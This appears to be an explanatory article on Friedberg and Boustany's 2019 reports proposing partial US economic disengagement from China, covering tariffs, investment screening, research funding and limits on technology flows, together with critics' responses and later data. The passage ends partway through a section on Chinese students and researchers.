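# Aaron Friedberg's 2019 Reports on Partial Economic Disengagement from China

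## The taskforce and its first report, February 2019

In 2019 Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton University, and Charles Boustany, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, wrote two reports on how the United States should manage its economic ties with China. *Answering China's Economic Challenge*, published in February, argued that China's disputed trade practices help keep its ruling party in power and that no trade deal was likely to end them. *Partial Disengagement*, published in November, proposed a strategy in response.

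From the early 1990s to about 2017, US governments of both parties pursued engagement with China, expanding trade and investment in the hope that it would liberalize. Donald Trump's administration broke with that policy in 2018. Between July and September it put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, after an official investigation into China's treatment of American intellectual property. China responded with tariffs on $110 billion of US goods. On December 1 Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and the first report came out near the end of that pause.

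In 2018 Congress also strengthened investment screening, which lets the government review foreign investments and block or alter those that threaten national security. It broadened export controls, which ban sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or require a licence to do so. These rules matter most for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Some observers had begun to speak of decoupling, a separation of the American and Chinese economies that can be full (nearly all trade and investment ends) or selective (only some sectors are cut). Friedberg said in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *NBR Taskforce Releases Report on Mapping New U.S. Economic Strategy toward China* (2019) that a "significant decoupling" might be coming even if negotiators reached a temporary settlement.

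The National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, set up a taskforce on the subject in May 2018 with a grant from the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a conservative grant-maker. Friedberg and Boustany chaired it. Friedberg had advised Vice President Dick Cheney on national security from 2003 to 2005. Boustany was a heart surgeon before serving six terms in the House. According to Brookings' *The Hon. Charles Boustany, M.D* (2019), he sat on the House committee responsible for tax and trade and co-chaired the US-China Working Group. The taskforce had about a dozen members and met five times in the second half of 2018. The co-chairs state that the views in its reports are theirs alone, so the reports are not consensus documents.

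### Two bets on engagement

American policymakers expected trade to give China's leaders a stake in the existing international order. As the economy matured, they would rely less on state planning and more on markets and law. Growth would create a middle class, which would eventually demand democracy, as had happened in parts of Europe and Asia. Boustany and Friedberg don't regard these expectations as naive. Social scientists had found that transitions to democracy go together with rising incomes, and American companies that wanted Chinese customers or cheap Chinese labour lobbied hard for China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The co-chairs call this policy of engagement a gamble that had so far failed to transform China.

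China's leaders, from Deng Xiaoping on, had in effect bet that they could take the capital, technology and export markets that engagement offered while blocking the political change it was supposed to bring. By 2019 they appeared to be succeeding. China was far richer and stronger, market reform had slowed soon after 2001, and by most accounts political repression was at its worst since the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s. Meanwhile, Chinese imports had hurt American manufacturing workers more, and for longer, than economists had expected.

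Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks this story misstates what US officials were trying to do. In *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (2019), he quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, who said in 1997 that political progress in China would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". He also finds a mixed record on trade. Chinese tariffs fell furthest after China joined the WTO, which is hard to reconcile with the co-chairs' statement that the economy stopped opening up after the 1990s. Barriers to trade in services fell in eight of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018 and rose in ten, mostly by a little. On civil and political rights, though, Johnston sees essentially no progress and considerable regression under Xi. His history weakens the charge that Washington was fooled, but it does less to weaken the case for a new policy,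 which depends on China's political system in 2019 rather than on what Albright's colleagues had hoped for.

### Mercantilist Leninism

Boustany and Friedberg call China's system "mercantilist Leninism". The Leninist part is the rule that the Communist Party must monopolize political power and, to keep that monopoly, have authority over everyone else in society, including companies. The mercantilist part comes from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, where rulers valued trade as a source of national power. Together they produce a view of trade very different from the one in economics textbooks. Although all countries can get richer at the same time, one can gain relative power only if another loses it. A government that trades for the sake of power will therefore see trade as a contest that only one side can win, even when both make money.

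The co-chairs use this to explain many Chinese policies. Growth pays for the army and the security services and gives people a reason to put up with one-party rule. But the old sources of growth, cheap labour and heavy construction, were running out. The leaders wanted higher productivity without loosening their control of the economy, so in 2015 they launched Made in China 2025, a plan to move into advanced manufacturing. Chinese firms and agencies acquired the technology they needed by doing research and buying foreign companies, but also by stealing it and by requiring foreign firms to transfer it in return for access to the Chinese market.

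Party leaders also wanted China to depend less on foreigners and foreigners to depend more on China. They had reason to worry about their own dependence, because a brief cut-off of American chips had threatened the survival of ZTE, a large Chinese telecommunications company. They had also already used other countries' dependence against them. In 2010 China cut exports of rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products require, during a maritime dispute with Japan. In 2017 it imposed undeclared sanctions on South Korea for accepting an American missile-defence radar. The co-chairs note that China had made no explicit attempt to use its large holdings of US debt as a weapon, since a sell-off would have hurt China too.

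If this account is right, US negotiators who asked the party to end subsidies and forced technology transfer were asking it to give up some of the tools it uses to rule. The co-chairs call these practices "features" of the system, not "bugs".

They attach some caveats. China is not a pure command economy; households and nominally private firms pursue their own interests, and the leaders often fail to get what they want. Policy has also varied over time, and in the 1990s some leaders were ready to take market reform further. The party's plans may also fail, because the population is ageing, debts are heavy and subsidies may be wasted. Later work suggests that the waste is considerable. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year and that the resulting misallocation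 lowers total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 1.2%. Still, leaders who want control and technological independence might accept those losses.

### An economist's dissent

Nicholas Lardy, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, sat on NBR's board of advisors and saw China's economy quite differently. *A preview of Nick Lardy's new book The State Strikes Back* (Batson, 2019) summarizes his position. Lardy had argued in 2014 that private companies, not planning or industrial policy, produced China's four decades of growth. His new book, published weeks before the taskforce's report, added that the state was now regaining ground at the private sector's expense and that this was hurting growth. In an interview with the China Leadership Monitor, Lardy said that state-owned industrial firms earned about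 one-third of the return on assets that private firms did, down from four-fifths before the global financial crisis. He thought growth might reach 8% a year for at least another decade if China returned to market-oriented reform.

The co-chairs saw a formidable strategy, but Lardy saw a drag on China's economy that a rival could reasonably leave alone. He also expected an American decoupling to do China little harm in the medium term, because Europe, Japan and other East Asian economies would probably keep trading with it, leaving the United States to bear most of the cost.

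Boustany and Friedberg could have given a decent answer, partly from Lardy himself. He told the same interviewer that Xi had come to see party control as paramount and a large state sector as necessary to it, and seemed willing to accept slower growth in return. That is close to the claim about features and bugs. The co-chairs' argument requires only that the party prefer control, even if control is inefficient. Later that year, in the roundtable *Nicholas R. Lardy's The State Strikes Back* (Pomeranz, Ang and colleagues, 2019), Lardy conceded that his 2014 prediction of continued market reform had been wrong. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz added that 53% of private firms had a party branch by the end of 2014, up from 16% in 2008, so ownership figures probably understate the party's reach.

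Later evidence partly supports each side. Huang and Véron (2022), in *The private sector advances in China*, found that private companies' share of the market value of China's 100 largest listed firms rose from 8% in 2010 to over 50% in 2020, then fell to 48% in 2021 after a regulatory crackdown on industries dominated by private firms. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (2026) put the share at 41% and growing in mid-2026. Private business has therefore done much better than a simple state takeover would imply, although the crackdown is a fair example of the power to intervene that the co-chairs had in mind.

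*China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), which the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that China's industrial policy has kept expanding. According to Rhodium Group's summary, China's leaders consider their past industrial policies largely successful. This finding seems the most relevant to the 2019 forecast, since leaders who think a policy works have little reason to bargain it away.

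### Six objectives and four options

From the diagnosis Boustany and Friedberg derive six objectives for US economic policy:

- Achieve the fastest growth the country can sustain, and spread the gains more evenly than in recent decades.
- Stay ahead of China in the technologies that matter most for commerce and war, by innovating faster and by slowing the spread of selected technologies to China.
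- Keep the combined economies of the United States and its allies well ahead of China's, mainly by helping the allies grow.
- Build the largest possible zone of market economies that follow common rules, and leave China a way in if its leaders change course.
- Reduce the openings that Chinese equipment, capital and supply chains give for spying, sabotage or pressure.
- Preserve some Chinese dependence on the United States, so that the threat of cutting it off can restrain China's leaders.

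Some of the objectives conflict in places. China's need for American technology gives the United States leverage, for instance, but restricting that technology pushes Chinese firms to find or build substitutes, which ends the leverage. The co-chairs say that dependence should be mutual and preferably tilted in America's favour, but they don't say how to choose when a measure serves one aim at the expense of another.

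The co-chairs then lay out four ways to manage the relationship over the next one to five years. The status quo is at one end, and its defenders might say that China's policies are less dangerous than critics claim, or will fail on their own. Containment is at the other end. It would mean a return to something like the early Cold War, with sharp cuts in trade, investment, travel and technology transfer, meant to slow China's growth and weaken the party. The co-chairs quickly reject both options as neither feasible nor desirable. They observe that even most supporters of engagement admit some Chinese practices need a response, while few of the harshest critics openly want to cut nearly all ties. These observations address how much support each option had, but the co-chairs don't estimate what either would cost, which leaves Lardy's version of the status quo largely unanswered.

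The two remaining options are a negotiated settlement, in which China returns to market reform, and partial disengagement, in which the United States limits its economic ties with China where security is at stake and perhaps encourages other countries to do the same. The United States could pursue partial disengagement if talks fail or while they continue.

### Why they doubted a settlement

The Trump administration wanted China to buy more American goods, open its market, and abandon the subsidies, cybertheft and forced technology transfers behind its industrial policy. Boustany and Friedberg cared little about the purchases. Most economists think the trade balance with a single country is almost useless as a measure of national welfare, and Chinese officials could raise their purchases to please Washington and cut them later. The United States could even shrink its deficit by selling more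 crops while losing its lead in advanced industries. A worthwhile deal would have to open China's market and change its industrial policies, and the co-chairs were pessimistic about that for four reasons.

The most basic reason is the party's own interest. Its leaders believe they need control of the economy to stay in power, and members of the elite and their families profit from the present system. The leaders also appeared to think the system was working. Xi had tied himself personally to several of the disputed programmes, so a large retreat would make him look weak.

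Even if Chinese negotiators promised reform, someone would have to decide whether China had kept the promise. The administration reportedly wanted to decide for itself, punish violations with new tariffs, and have China agree in advance not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine a rising power accepting its main rival as judge and enforcer. If international tribunals decided instead, Americans would expect years of litigation. The co-chairs suggest that a credible agreement might have to look more like an arms control treaty than a trade deal.

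The trade figures seem to favour the United States if it tries to force concessions from China. In 2017 China's exports to the United States were worth about 4.3% of Chinese GDP, while US exports to China were worth slightly less than 1% of US GDP. By this measure China had over four times as much at stake, and some US officials, including Trump, seemed to expect that China would soon give in.

The co-chairs were less sure, because bargaining strength depends on willingness to bear losses as well as exposure to them. Chinese officials had aimed their tariffs at soybeans and other farm goods from areas that voted for Trump in 2016, and he would need those voters again in 2020. Xi faced no such election, and his government was cushioning the slowdown with tax cuts, easier money and infrastructure spending. The damage to American consumers was still tiny. The economist Martin Feldstein calculated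 that a 25% tax on $200 billion of imports comes to $50 billion, or 0.25% of a $20 trillion economy. But the early tariffs had fallen mainly on goods that businesses buy, and the next round would affect ordinary shoppers. Export shares also leave out supply chains. Losing certain Chinese components, metals or chemicals could do more harm than their price suggests, especially if the United States needed to build weapons quickly.

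Their final reason for some limits doesn't depend on the forecast that the talks would fail. Even if China dropped its subsidies and opened its market, it would still be a military rival, and the United States would still want to keep some technologies from it and to keep Chinese companies out of sensitive supply chains.

The forecast has held up fairly well. The two governments signed a trade deal in January 2020, but Liza Tobin, who coordinated China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and then Joe Biden, writes that the negotiations failed to produce meaningful structural reforms. In *China's Brute Force Economics*, she also describes the disputed practices as features of a long-term strategy that would probably outlast Xi.

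### Advice for the talks of 2019

Boustany and Friedberg still thought a settlement was worth pursuing, and they made four recommendations for the months ahead. The first was to keep up the pressure. They called tariffs an imperfect tool that distorts markets and taxes Americans, but tariffs had brought Chinese officials into negotiations, and the administration should lift them only in return for significant, verifiable progress. They also wanted officials to stop promising a quick and "incredible" deal and to prepare the public for a long contest with some costs at home.

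Their third recommendation was a coalition, and they compared shares of world GDP. The United States produced 24.00% and China 15.16%, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The European Union, which then included Britain, produced 21.40%. The countries in the CPTPP, a trade pact that Japan and ten other Pacific nations had concluded after Trump withdrew the United States from its predecessor, produced 13.23%. Together with the United States, these two groups produced 58.63%, nearly four times China's share. Without the EU, the ratio falls to about 2.5 to one.

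These shares use market exchange rates, which make China's economy look smaller than a comparison adjusted for price levels would. More importantly, they measure the pressure a coalition could apply only if its members agreed to act. In early 2019 the United States was in trade disputes with several of the governments whose support it needed, and its steel and aluminium tariffs had hit allies as well as China. A purely bilateral deal with China could make matters worse by diverting surplus Chinese goods to European and Asian markets. The co-chairs therefore urged the administration to settle its disputes with allies promptly, call a summit of advanced industrial nations, seek to join the CPTPP on renegotiated terms, and keep open the possibility of a tariff-free pact with the EU. This reliance on allies was the weakest part of the plan if Lardy was right about how Europe and Japan would behave.

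The last recommendation was to strengthen defences whatever happened in the talks, with allied governments coordinating their export controls and sharing information about Chinese investments. The co-chairs also suggested a new scoring system for Chinese companies, modelled on the credit scores that lenders use for individuals, to give governments and firms up-to-date information on how reliable a prospective partner was. They did not specify who would run it or what would count towards a score. A credit score predicts future conduct largely from past conduct, but by the co-chairs' own diagnosis the party can give orders to any company when it chooses, so a clean record is weak evidence of what a company would do under orders.

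The co-chairs acknowledged that measures like these would by themselves partly separate the Chinese and Western economies. They wrote that the extent of the separation would depend largely on whether China's leaders proved able to change their ways, and they left the costs and benefits of going further to their second report.

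## What partial disengagement meant: the strategy of November 2019

By November 2019 the tariff war was sixteen months old, and China had shown no sign of giving up its subsidies or its demands for foreign technology. In *Partial Disengagement*, Boustany and Friedberg turned from how to change China's policies to how the United States should live with them. They proposed "partial disengagement," a relationship in which both economies are partly closed to each other and American limits apply mainly where security is at stake. They published an article version in *The Washington Quarterly* in January 2020.

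### Four possible relationships

Boustany and Friedberg drew a diagram of four possible relationships, which differ in how open each economy is to the other. The diagram resembles the first report's list of options, but it shows where the relationship could end up.

| Relationship | US economy | Chinese economy | The co-chairs' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | Open | Open | The best outcome if political reform follows, but unlikely under the Communist Party |
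| Status quo before 2017 | Open | Partly closed | Harmful to US security and future growth |
| Partial disengagement | Partly closed | Partly closed | The immediate aim |
| Cold War or containment | Closed | Closed | Risky, because the United States might isolate itself |

They thought the status quo harmful because Chinese companies could sell and invest in the United States while China kept American companies out of the sectors it called strategic. Over time this could slow American growth and help China gain relative power. China had also begun to disengage on its own. It was buying less foreign telecommunications equipment and looking for customers to replace Americans through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad.

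Containment would probably hurt China more than the United States at first, since China depended more on the relationship. After that, the result would depend on other countries. If the other industrial democracies joined in, China would suffer more. If Washington tried to force them to join and damaged its relations with them, the United States could end up poorer, weaker and less secure. The diagram omits other countries for simplicity, but the co-chairs' verdict on containment depends almost entirely on how those countries would respond.

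The co-chairs also saw a contradiction in Trump's policy. His administration was using tariffs to make China open its economy, which was the old goal of engagement pursued by rougher means. At the same time, it was closing parts of the American economy through investment screening, export controls and rules on government purchases. The tariffs served both purposes, which conflict. Tariffs can win reforms only if Chinese leaders believe that Washington will lift them in return, but companies will move factories out of China only if they believe the tariffs will stay.

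Boustany and Friedberg rank partial disengagement ahead of a more open Chinese economy, which they treat as a distant hope. They concede that moderate market reform under party rule could make China a more capable and dangerous rival. They still recommend pressing for reforms, but given this risk, it is unclear how much they should want them.

### A selective ceasefire on tariffs

Both countries were losing exports and paying more for some imports, and companies were putting off investment until they knew what would happen next. Boustany and Friedberg considered three ways forward.

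The administration could lift all the tariffs it had imposed since January 2018. This would give up its leverage, and the co-chairs thought it an obvious mistake unless China made broad concessions that outsiders could verify. Alternatively, the administration could keep all the tariffs and prepare for an indefinite struggle. Companies would then know what to expect, but the costs would continue. Even if the total loss was small, some producers and many middle- and lower-income consumers could suffer, and their complaints might push Congress and the president to abandon the tariffs altogether.

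The co-chairs preferred a selective ceasefire. For example, the United States could lower its barriers to Chinese clothing, toys, furniture and consumer electronics, and in return China could drop its tariffs on American farm goods and raw materials. Washington would keep its tariffs where it could show that Chinese producers were damaging viable American competitors through unfair practices, such as the use of stolen intellectual property. It would also keep them where it wanted to reduce dependence on China and move supply chains to other countries.

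The main argument for this is political, since the government can probably keep its other tariffs for longer if it removes the ones that shoppers and farmers notice most. But the bargain looks better for Washington than for Beijing. China would give up its pressure on farm states, while the United States could keep taxing products from the industries China most wanted to build. The co-chairs leave open whether China would accept. They also admit they don't know which new supply chains the government should prefer, or what tools could shape them.

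### Sabotage and dependence

Whatever happened to the tariffs, Boustany and Friedberg wanted stronger defences. One purpose was to prevent surveillance and sabotage. A corrupted piece of equipment, or even a single component, can let a foreign government copy information or shut down a network. The co-chairs make no exception for private Chinese companies, since Chinese security law binds them too. How far to exclude their products depends on where the products would go:

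- **Federal agencies** should buy nothing from Chinese companies, with a possible exception for routine items that pose no conceivable risk.
- **Telecommunications networks** should contain no Chinese-made equipment. Similar rules will probably have to cover power generation, railways, water systems and law enforcement, whether the owners are public or private.
- **Weapons and defence communications** may need checks on every component, back to its source.
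- **The rest of the economy** should remain free to buy Chinese information technology.

The last point was a criticism of Trump, who in May 2019 had signed an order broad enough to let the Commerce Department ban almost any Chinese telecommunications product from American businesses. The co-chairs thought a blanket ban would be costly and intrusive, especially where no other supplier existed, and they couldn't see how it would improve security.

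Their other concern was supply. The co-chairs had already warned that losing Chinese inputs could slow weapons production. They now named the inputs that American arms makers relied on heavily: rare earths, specialized alloys, printed circuit boards and the propellants in missiles and munitions. China might also threaten to withhold drugs, or the chemicals used to make them.

Almost any industry can claim to be essential to defence, and the co-chairs warned that such claims can become an excuse for protectionism. The Trump administration had used defence to justify its steel and aluminium tariffs on allies, and had threatened tariffs on European car parts on the same grounds. The co-chairs thought most of the protected industries had little to do with modern defence production. In the Second World War, car factories could switch to making tanks, but high-performance ships and aircraft now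 need specialized metals and plants.

The co-chairs wanted officials to begin with realistic scenarios, including a long conventional war with China, and to estimate how many weapons, drugs and other supplies each would require. They could then look for imports from China whose loss would cause shortages. Stockpiles or allied suppliers might prevent some of these shortages, and the government could help companies build capacity at home to prevent the rest. This is a good test for requests for protection, since an industry would have to show which shortage protecting it would prevent. Industries could still lobby over the scenarios, a problem the co-chairs don't discuss.

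### Research, debt and political consensus

Restrictions alone would not keep the United States ahead. Boustany and Friedberg call their domestic programme "self-strengthening", a term for China's attempts to modernize in the later nineteenth century. They start with economic growth, which pays for armed forces, intelligence and foreign aid without severe cuts elsewhere. In an advanced economy, growth depends on innovation, which needs investment in research and education. The government can't keep up its share of that investment if interest on its debt absorbs the money. Controlling the debt requires a political agreement to raise taxes, slow the growth of pension and health spending, or both. Voters are more likely to accept these sacrifices if they benefit from economic growth.

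Companies won't do all the necessary research themselves, because basic science takes a long time to pay off and much of the benefit goes to others. The co-chairs therefore wanted major new public spending on science and education. They cited a Council on Foreign Relations proposal to return federal research funding to its historical average of 1.1% of GDP, or about $230 billion a year. They also wanted to keep attracting talented immigrants, who by one estimate made up more than half of American science and engineering workers with doctorates. They worried that robotics and artificial intelligence, which the country needed to compete, might destroy jobs and with them public support for the competition.

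They expected China's research spending to pass America's by about 2030 if existing trends continued. In 2019 it was 88% of US spending when adjusted for what money buys in each country, but only 45% at market exchange rates. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that China moved ahead on the adjusted measure in 2024. China spent $1.028 trillion and the United States $1.009 trillion, according to figures cited by the Association of American Universities.

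The projection came true about six years early, but only when spending is adjusted for price differences. At market exchange rates, China's R&D spending was still about 50% of the US level in 2024. The adjusted comparison is also inexact, because statisticians designed the price adjustment for whole economies rather than for research spending. The OECD calculates that if four yuan buy as much research as a dollar, instead of the 3.5 in its latest estimate, China's spending was only 90–95% of the US level. China's spending kept rising in 2025, reaching 3.93 trillion yuan (about $585 billion at market rates), or 2.8% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

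The co-chairs took their budget forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the federal budget for Congress. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) gives the actual results for fiscal 2025.

| Share of GDP | 2019 projection for 2029 | Actual, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending | 23% | 23.1% |
| Debt held by the public | 93% | 99.4% |
| Net interest | 3% | 3.2% |
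| Defence | 2.5% | 2.9% |

Interest therefore overtook defence at least four years early, even though defence spending was a larger share of GDP than projected for 2029. The gap has since grown. Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, puts net interest at $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026 and the deficit at $1.99 trillion.

The warning about debt was right, which is a problem for the strategy because its research programme needed money that the budget was unlikely to provide. Boustany and Friedberg called the necessary compromises "virtually impossible to imagine" at the time, and thought it might take a shock like Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, or the attack on Pearl Harbor to bring them about. Without one, they could only urge political leaders to explain the danger. In 2025 the federal research budget fell by 7.9% after inflation, according to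 the OECD.

### A trading system for some countries

The co-chairs, Boustany and Friedberg, wanted the United States to keep trying to reform the WTO, but not to wait for reform before acting. They favoured plurilateral agreements, which a group of willing countries can make without the consent of every WTO member. Together these agreements would form a partial open trading system whose members follow the same rules and jointly defend themselves against countries that don't.

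The co-chairs started from the fact that most of the world's production networks centre on North America, Europe and Asia. The United States would link these regions through trade and investment agreements, beginning with the European Union and as many Asian market economies as possible. The co-chairs repeated their advice to pursue a major agreement with Europe and to seek entry to the CPTPP, for which a limited deal with Japan in September 2019 provided an opening. The United States and the EU would also immediately begin work on common standards for new technologies and postpone their older trade disputes. The co-chairs worried that if Chinese companies led in a technology, they could shape its standards to suit themselves and force everyone else to adapt.

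Countries would have to meet enforceable standards to take part. Those without market economies would get worse terms or stay out, although China could eventually join if it qualified. The co-chairs expected the members to grow faster together and China to fall behind if it refused to change. They also wanted the democracies to pool money for infrastructure in poorer countries, as an alternative to the Belt and Road. On internet policy, they wanted the democracies to stay open to one another but keep some barriers against China.

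This plan had more to offer allies than a demand to stop trading with China, since it included better access to the American market. On Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, the co-chairs advised Washington to help develop competing products and to avoid public threats, which elected leaders abroad would feel obliged to reject. They blamed the lack of a common front mainly on Trump's trade disputes with friendly countries. That explanation is convenient for their strategy, because it means the United States could solve much of the problem by changing its own behaviour.

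### The case against disengagement

Four months earlier, Jonathan Pollack and Jeffrey Bader of the Brookings Institution had argued that the obstacle was more fundamental. Bader had been President Obama's senior adviser on Asia from 2009 to 2011. In *Looking Before We Leap* (Pollack and Bader 2019), they accept many of the complaints about China but see almost no support abroad for separating from it, and they call disengagement without allies "a road to nowhere". Asian allies had built their supply chains around China, and several important partners were unwilling to give up Huawei's cheap, good equipment.

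Pollack and Bader also expected disengagement to change China for the worse. American pressure was already helping the officials who wanted more self-sufficiency, and hundreds of millions of young Chinese might conclude that the United States meant to deny their country its rightful place. They feared arms build-ups, more nationalism and less room for Chinese reformers. Like the co-chairs, they saw a contradiction in Trump's policy, since he seemed to want both a weaker Chinese competitor and a more market-oriented China.

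Much of this criticism applies to a broader separation than Boustany and Friedberg proposed. Pollack and Bader opposed the idea of disengaging wherever possible, including from scientific and academic exchanges. They recommended working more closely with allies, fixing problems at home and staying open to Chinese students, and Boustany and Friedberg recommended versions of all three. Pollack and Bader also accepted defensive measures against Huawei if a careful review of the facts justified them.

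The objection about allies still has force, because the co-chairs needed other governments to limit Chinese technology and to join agreements that would put China at a disadvantage. They could answer the objection about China's reaction by saying that they wanted to keep an advantage in critical technologies, not to hold China down. But a Chinese leader might see little difference, because those technologies were also supposed to produce future wealth and military power.

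In a later debate among Kerry, Lovely and colleagues, *Is US security dependent on limiting China's economic growth?*, Liza Tobin argues that the United States should oppose China's tactics rather than its growth. She doesn't expect China's leaders to believe that this is the American aim, since they distrusted American intentions even during engagement. If she is right, moderation will win little goodwill from them, though it may still reassure allies. Cameron Kerry warns in the same debate that a broad attempt to block China's rise would inflame Chinese nationalism.

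The political scientist Thomas Christensen (2023) argues in *Mutually Assured Disruption* that production networks spanning Asia have helped keep the peace and that decoupling would make conflict more likely. He too accepts that governments must sometimes intervene to protect security and make supply chains more resilient. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many links a government can cut before trade stops restraining conflict. The co-chairs wanted to preserve some Chinese dependence for this reason, but they never say how much would be enough.

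### What a break would cost

The co-chairs give no estimate of what their strategy would cost. In August 2026 the economists David Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg published one for a complete end to US trade with China, in the Hoover Institution's *The Cost of Decoupling with China*. They ask how much American households would pay to keep their access to Chinese goods and services, and they give a rule of thumb:

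*Loss as a share of consumption ≈ imports from China as a share of consumption ÷ trade elasticity*

The trade elasticity measures how easily Americans can replace Chinese goods. Imports from China were worth about 1.6% of US consumption in 2025. By this rule, the loss is about 0.3% if the elasticity is five and 1.6% if it is one.

For a gradual, predictable break, Baqaee and Malmberg estimate a loss of about 0.3% of consumption in the short run and 0.6% in the long run. The loss grows over time because China also supplies machinery and parts. Without them, American companies pay more to build and maintain their productive capacity, and wages eventually fall. In *Long-Run Effects of Trade Wars* (2025), Baqaee and Malmberg found that recent US tariffs could reduce consumption by 2.6% if the stock of equipment and buildings adjusts, but by 0.6% if it stays fixed.

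The low estimate for a gradual break assumes that people have time to find substitutes and that prices can guide them. A sudden break would cost much more, especially if the government imposed price controls and rationing. Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier (2025) studied a break between geopolitical blocs in a model where wages are rigid and companies can't easily swap one input for another. They found losses roughly five times higher in the short run than in the long run. Baqaee and Malmberg found the opposite pattern, probably because their short-run figure already assumes a gradual break.

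A full break would have cost more when the co-chairs were writing. Imports from China were worth 4.0% of US consumption in 2018, so the same rule implies a loss two and a half times as large, or about 1.5% in the long run. But Boustany and Friedberg proposed a much narrower break, in which Americans would keep buying Chinese clothes, toys and furniture. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) models a break in electronic equipment alone and finds little effect on other sectors. Partial disengagement would therefore probably cost much less than a full break, although the goods a government restricts for strategic reasons may be harder to replace than most.

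The difference between gradual and sudden breaks also supports the co-chairs' work on supply dependence. Washington can reduce its imports slowly, but a Chinese embargo or a war over Taiwan would leave no time to adjust. However, companies can prepare only for limits they can foresee, and in 2019 the co-chairs were already complaining that Trump's erratic tariff policy was discouraging investment.

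## Investment, researchers and exports: the proposed limits on technology flows

Companies most needed to plan ahead in technology, where Boustany and Friedberg wanted limits that would outlast any trade deal. They wanted to guard against sabotage and supply cut-offs, and also to slow technology diffusion, the spread of technical knowledge, equipment and skills between countries. Better policing could deal with theft, but China had acquired much of its foreign technology legally, by investing in American companies, buying from them, or sending people to study and work in the United States. Boustany and Friedberg wanted different limits on each of these routes.

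### A margin of advantage

The co-chairs said their purpose was to keep a margin of advantage in critical technologies, "not to hold China down." In the first report, Boustany and Friedberg had also said that the United States couldn't expect a constant lead in every field.

A country can protect a lead by advancing faster or by slowing its rival. Spending more on American research helps the United States advance faster without taking anything from China, but limits on technology flows work only if Chinese companies get some technologies later, or pay more for them, than they otherwise would. The co-chairs explain that Chinese leaders were counting on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) to keep the economy growing as wages rose. If American limits slow the spread of such technologies to China, they will probably slow its growth as well.

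The distinction therefore doesn't accurately describe the limits' effects. It could still serve as a promise that Washington would stop adding limits once its lead was large enough. But the co-chairs never specify how large that is or how to measure it. They also don't firmly rule out going further, and in the first report they say only that a policy of actively slowing China's progress seemed unlikely "at least for now". Rasser (2023) testified to Congress that in 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, replaced the premise of a relative advantage over China with the goal of as large a lead as possible. A government with that goal has no obvious point at which to stop adding limits.

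### Chinese investment

The co-chairs proposed a graded rule, which they called preliminary. The government should tightly restrict direct Chinese investment in sensitive areas, stay as open as possible to Chinese citizens who want to study or work in the United States, and set export controls somewhere in between. This order makes most sense as a ranking of how much Americans would lose from each restriction. They would lose little by turning away Chinese capital and a good deal by turning away Chinese scientists, but the loss from refusing to sell technology was much harder to estimate.

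Until 2018 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, mainly reviewed deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. A Chinese fund could often avoid review by buying a small stake in a start-up, even if the stake came with a board seat or access to the company's technology. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended review to minority investments of this kind in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also covered some purchases of property near military sites and required certain deals to be reported to the committee.

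Boustany and Friedberg thought the law was an appropriate but partial response. Chinese investment had grown quickly in electronics, robotics, energy and biotechnology, and the investors included nominally private companies that the government funded or directed. The co-chairs also wanted close scrutiny of investments in companies that hold data on Americans. They mentioned genetic data, which might help Chinese companies develop medicines and could conceivably help someone develop biological weapons.

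They expected little harm to American innovation because Chinese capital made up a small share of foreign investment in the United States and an even smaller share of total investment. They also thought China had little room to retaliate, since it already kept Western companies out of the sectors it considered strategic. These arguments are reasonable for the country as a whole, but they offer less reassurance to a start-up in an unfashionable field whose only willing investor is Chinese.

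The co-chairs also predicted that the mere possibility of a review would discourage some deals. *Degrees of Separation*, a 2021 study by Segal, Reynolds and Roberts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the reforms had contributed to a sharp fall in Chinese direct investment. By 2020 direct investment between the two countries was at its lowest since 2009, and venture capital flows had also declined. Investors had clearly been deterred, but these figures don't measure any harm to American research.

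### Students and researchers

In 2018 the Trump administration considered refusing visas to all Chinese students. FBI director Christopher Wray had warned that China was using professors, scientists and students as "nontraditional collectors" of technology. Boustany and Friedberg accepted that China did this but opposed a general ban. They began by asking how many people could plausibly be involved.

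About 340,000 Chinese nationals were studying in the United States, and around 15% of them, or 51,000, were doctoral students. Most of the other 289,000 were at secondary school, in college or taking master's degrees, and were very unlikely to see anything that could endanger American security. Some of the 51,000 were working in political science, economics or other fields whose findings the government has no reason to control. The FBI itself thought that the likely collectors were mostly postgraduate and postdoctoral researchers. (Postdoctoral researchers are not students, so the 51,000 leaves them out.)

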